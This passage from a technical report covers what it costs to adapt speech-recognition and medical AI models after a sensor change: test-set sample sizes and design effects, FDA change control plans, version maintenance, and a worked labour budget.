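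The figures are also hard to reconcile. If "time" means hours of labour, they imply that a cleared or expert labeller earns only twice as much per hour as a crowd worker, which seems low for a pathologist. If it means the time until the labels are ready, it could include security checks and legal agreements. A multiple of 100 is plausible for some data, since a doctor may spend minutes on a scan while a crowd worker labels a photograph in seconds, but it isn't a measured average.

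A higher price per label doesn't change the ratio in DARPA's claim about adaptation, because it applies equally to labels for an adapted model and for a new one. But adaptation then saves more money in absolute terms, and the test set costs more in both cases.

### How many test examples are enough

A developer who adapts a model with 50 examples still needs thousands to measure the result precisely. If a model's true accuracy is p and the developer wants to measure it to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the number of independent examples needed is

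n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / e²

Measuring an accuracy of 90% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 3,460, labelled test examples. A margin of two points takes about 865. These numbers don't depend on the amount of training data, so a method that adapts with fewer labels still needs just as many for testing.

The word "independent" matters a great deal in speech. One person may have a strong accent, a cold or a habit of sitting far from the microphone, and the recogniser will then get many of that person's words wrong. A thousand words from one talker therefore reveal much less about customers in general than ten words from each of a hundred talkers. Statisticians multiply the required number of examples by the design effect:

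design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

Here m is the number of words per talker and r is the correlation between errors on two words from the same talker. If each talker says 200 words and r is 0.02, the design effect is about 5. The test then needs about 17,200 words instead of 3,460 independent ones, which is nearly two hours of speech from 86 people.

Longer recordings can't make up for too few talkers. With r at 0.02, each talker counts as at most 1/0.02 = 50 independent words, however long they speak. Ten talkers therefore count as at most 500 words, so the margin of error can't fall below 2.6 points.

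Hours of test audio from a few voices can measure a model's error rate on those voices precisely but still give a poor estimate for other speakers. Mathur and colleagues, for example, took their British and Indian accented speech from a speech synthesiser with only five or six voices. Models fine-tuned on one of these accents had an error rate of about 5% on that accent, compared with 11.4% on American speech for the model trained on 251 real Americans. The team suggests that the small number of voices made the task easier.

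The formula also treats each word as either right or wrong, while WER counts inserted words too. A common solution is to resample the talkers. Software draws a random set of talkers from the test, allowing the same talker to be drawn more than once, and calculates the WER for that set. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error.

Replay also reduces the number of test examples needed, because it lets an operator compare two devices on the same sentences. If accuracy is about 90% on both devices, measuring the difference to within one percentage point takes about 6,900 independent examples per device when the test sets are different. If both devices record the same examples and only 6% of them are right on one device and wrong on the other, about 2,300 are enough.

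A first check can be much smaller. If an operator transcribes 50 words from each of 20 customers and finds a WER of 20%, then with r at 0.02 the margin is about 3.5 points, small enough to show that the old rate of 10% no longer holds. Typing those 1,000 words takes less than half an hour.

### Approval of a changed medical device

Some changes also need a regulator's permission. In the United States, the maker of a medical device, including software that uses a trained model to help with diagnosis, must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

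*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA replaced it in August 2025 with the current final guidance. The basic rule is the same in both versions. The plan covers only certain changes, and others can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Most of the guidance is recommendations, but the law behind it is binding.

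A plan has three parts: a list of the specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The list can include new makes or models of the equipment that supplies the input, the kind of change that causes sensor shift. In a hypothetical FDA example, software that analyses skin lesions was tested with one camera, and its plan allows phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. When the manufacturer shows that two more phones give statistically equivalent results, it can add them without a new application. The plan doesn't include heat-sensing cameras, so adding one requires a new application.

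With a plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a new decision, but it still has to do the testing. It should produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it on file. The test data should be separate from the data used for training and tuning. The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. If the new version misses a target set in advance and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must not release the change under the plan.

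A listed change can still require an application if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but needs a new authorisation because it had to use a different method to establish the right answers. The same could happen to a cancer detector's manufacturer that planned for three pathologists to label each slide but could find only one.

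Reusing the old model helps most at this stage. A plan can cover retraining with data from a new scanner, and it should justify any change to the network's structure. A completely different model would probably fall outside a plan written for the old one. A manufacturer doesn't get this benefit if it has no plan, or if its plan leaves out new equipment.

Related rules are still changing. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency intends to finalise it in the year to September 2027. Outside the United States, an international forum of device regulators has published final guidance on change plans for all medical software, according to *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Medmarc, 2026). The forum's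 guidance also assumes that a device's intended use stays the same.

### Keeping many versions working

Each adapted model is another version to maintain. Low-rank adapters take little storage, but each still needs its own tests. A company with separate adapters for 12 microphones has to retrain and retest all 12 if it replaces the base model. If it uses one shared model instead, it has only one version to store but must still test every microphone after each update, because a change that improves accuracy on one can reduce it on another.

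Users may also have different versions at the same time. The FDA asks manufacturers to say whether a change will reach every device or only certain hospitals, to describe the version a user has, and to say whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. If another company supplies the underlying model, that company's updates are another source of change. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which raises the monitoring of such models but sets no requirements.

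Testing every combination of conditions multiplies the number of tests. Mathur and colleagues used six microphones, three accents and four noise conditions, which makes 72 combinations. A 5.4-hour test for each comes to 389 hours of audio. Repeating these tests in five rooms would make 360 combinations and 1,944 hours.

Testers can reduce the work by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. The six microphones, four noises and three accents make 72 combinations, but 24 tests can cover every pair. Each test uses a different pairing of microphone and noise, and testers spread the accents evenly so that each is also tested with every microphone and every noise. This approach can miss a failure that occurs only with one particular combination of microphone, accent and noise.

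Testing each change alone saves even more work but can give the wrong total. On the ReSpeaker, an Indian accent added 18.1 points to the error rate of a model trained on American speech. Rain added 18.6 points in a test with the USB microphone, and moving from the ReSpeaker to the PlayStation Eye added 1.0. These add up to 37.7 points, but when Mathur and colleagues made all three changes together, the error rate rose by only 29.8 points, from 12.86% to 42.68%. The comparison is rough because the rain test used a different microphone. One likely reason for the gap is that several changes can affect the same word, which counts as only one error.

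### A budget for replacing one microphone

Suppose a company replaces the microphone in a voice-controlled product and the recogniser's accuracy falls. It can adapt the old recogniser or train a new one from random weights. The budget below counts hours of paid work and leaves out computing and equipment. All the figures are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- **Labelled speech** takes seven hours of work per hour of audio, five to transcribe it and two to record it.
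- **The test set** contains two hours of speech from 86 people. Recording takes half an hour of staff time per person, or 43 hours, and transcription takes ten.
- **Adaptation** needs ten hours of labelled speech from the new microphone.
- **A new recogniser** needs 1,000 hours of labelled speech, which is about the size of LibriSpeech.
- **Replaying** 1,000 hours of old recordings takes six weeks but only 40 hours of staff time, because the equipment runs unattended.

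| Work, in hours | Adapt the old model | New model, new speech only | New model, old speech replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and diagnose the problem | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Build the test set | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Obtain training data | 70 | 7,000 | 40 |
| Train and tune | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Release and support for a year | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **243** | **7,333** | **373** |

Adapting a model costs 3% as much as training a new one only on new speech, but 65% as much as training one on replayed speech. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

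| Assumption | Adapt | New model | Adaptation as a share of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, new speech only | 243 | 7,333 | 3% |
| Transcription takes 10 hours per hour of audio | 303 | 12,343 | 2% |
| Transcription takes 250 hours per hour of audio | 3,183 | 252,823 | 1% |
| Adaptation needs 100 hours of speech | 873 | 7,333 | 12% |
| The new model needs 100 hours of speech | 243 | 1,033 | 24% |
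| The new model can use replayed speech | 243 | 373 | 65% |

The result depends mainly on whether the new model can reuse the old transcripts. Even DARPA's fifty-fold increase in labelling time, in the third row, changes the share by only two points. If adaptation also used replayed speech, it would take 213 hours, or 57% of the time needed for the new model. If the new model were instead a free public one fine-tuned on the same ten hours, both options would take about the same small amount of time.

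Detection, testing, release and support take up 133 of the 243 hours budgeted for adaptation, more than half. A method that needed one hour of labelled speech instead of ten would cut the data by 90% but the total work by only 26%, to 180 hours.

A regulated product adds the cost of applying for approval. Suppose an application takes 1,000 hours to prepare and the new model would use replayed speech. Adaptation then costs 91% as much as the new model if both need an application, and 18% as much if an authorised plan covers the adaptation but not the new model.
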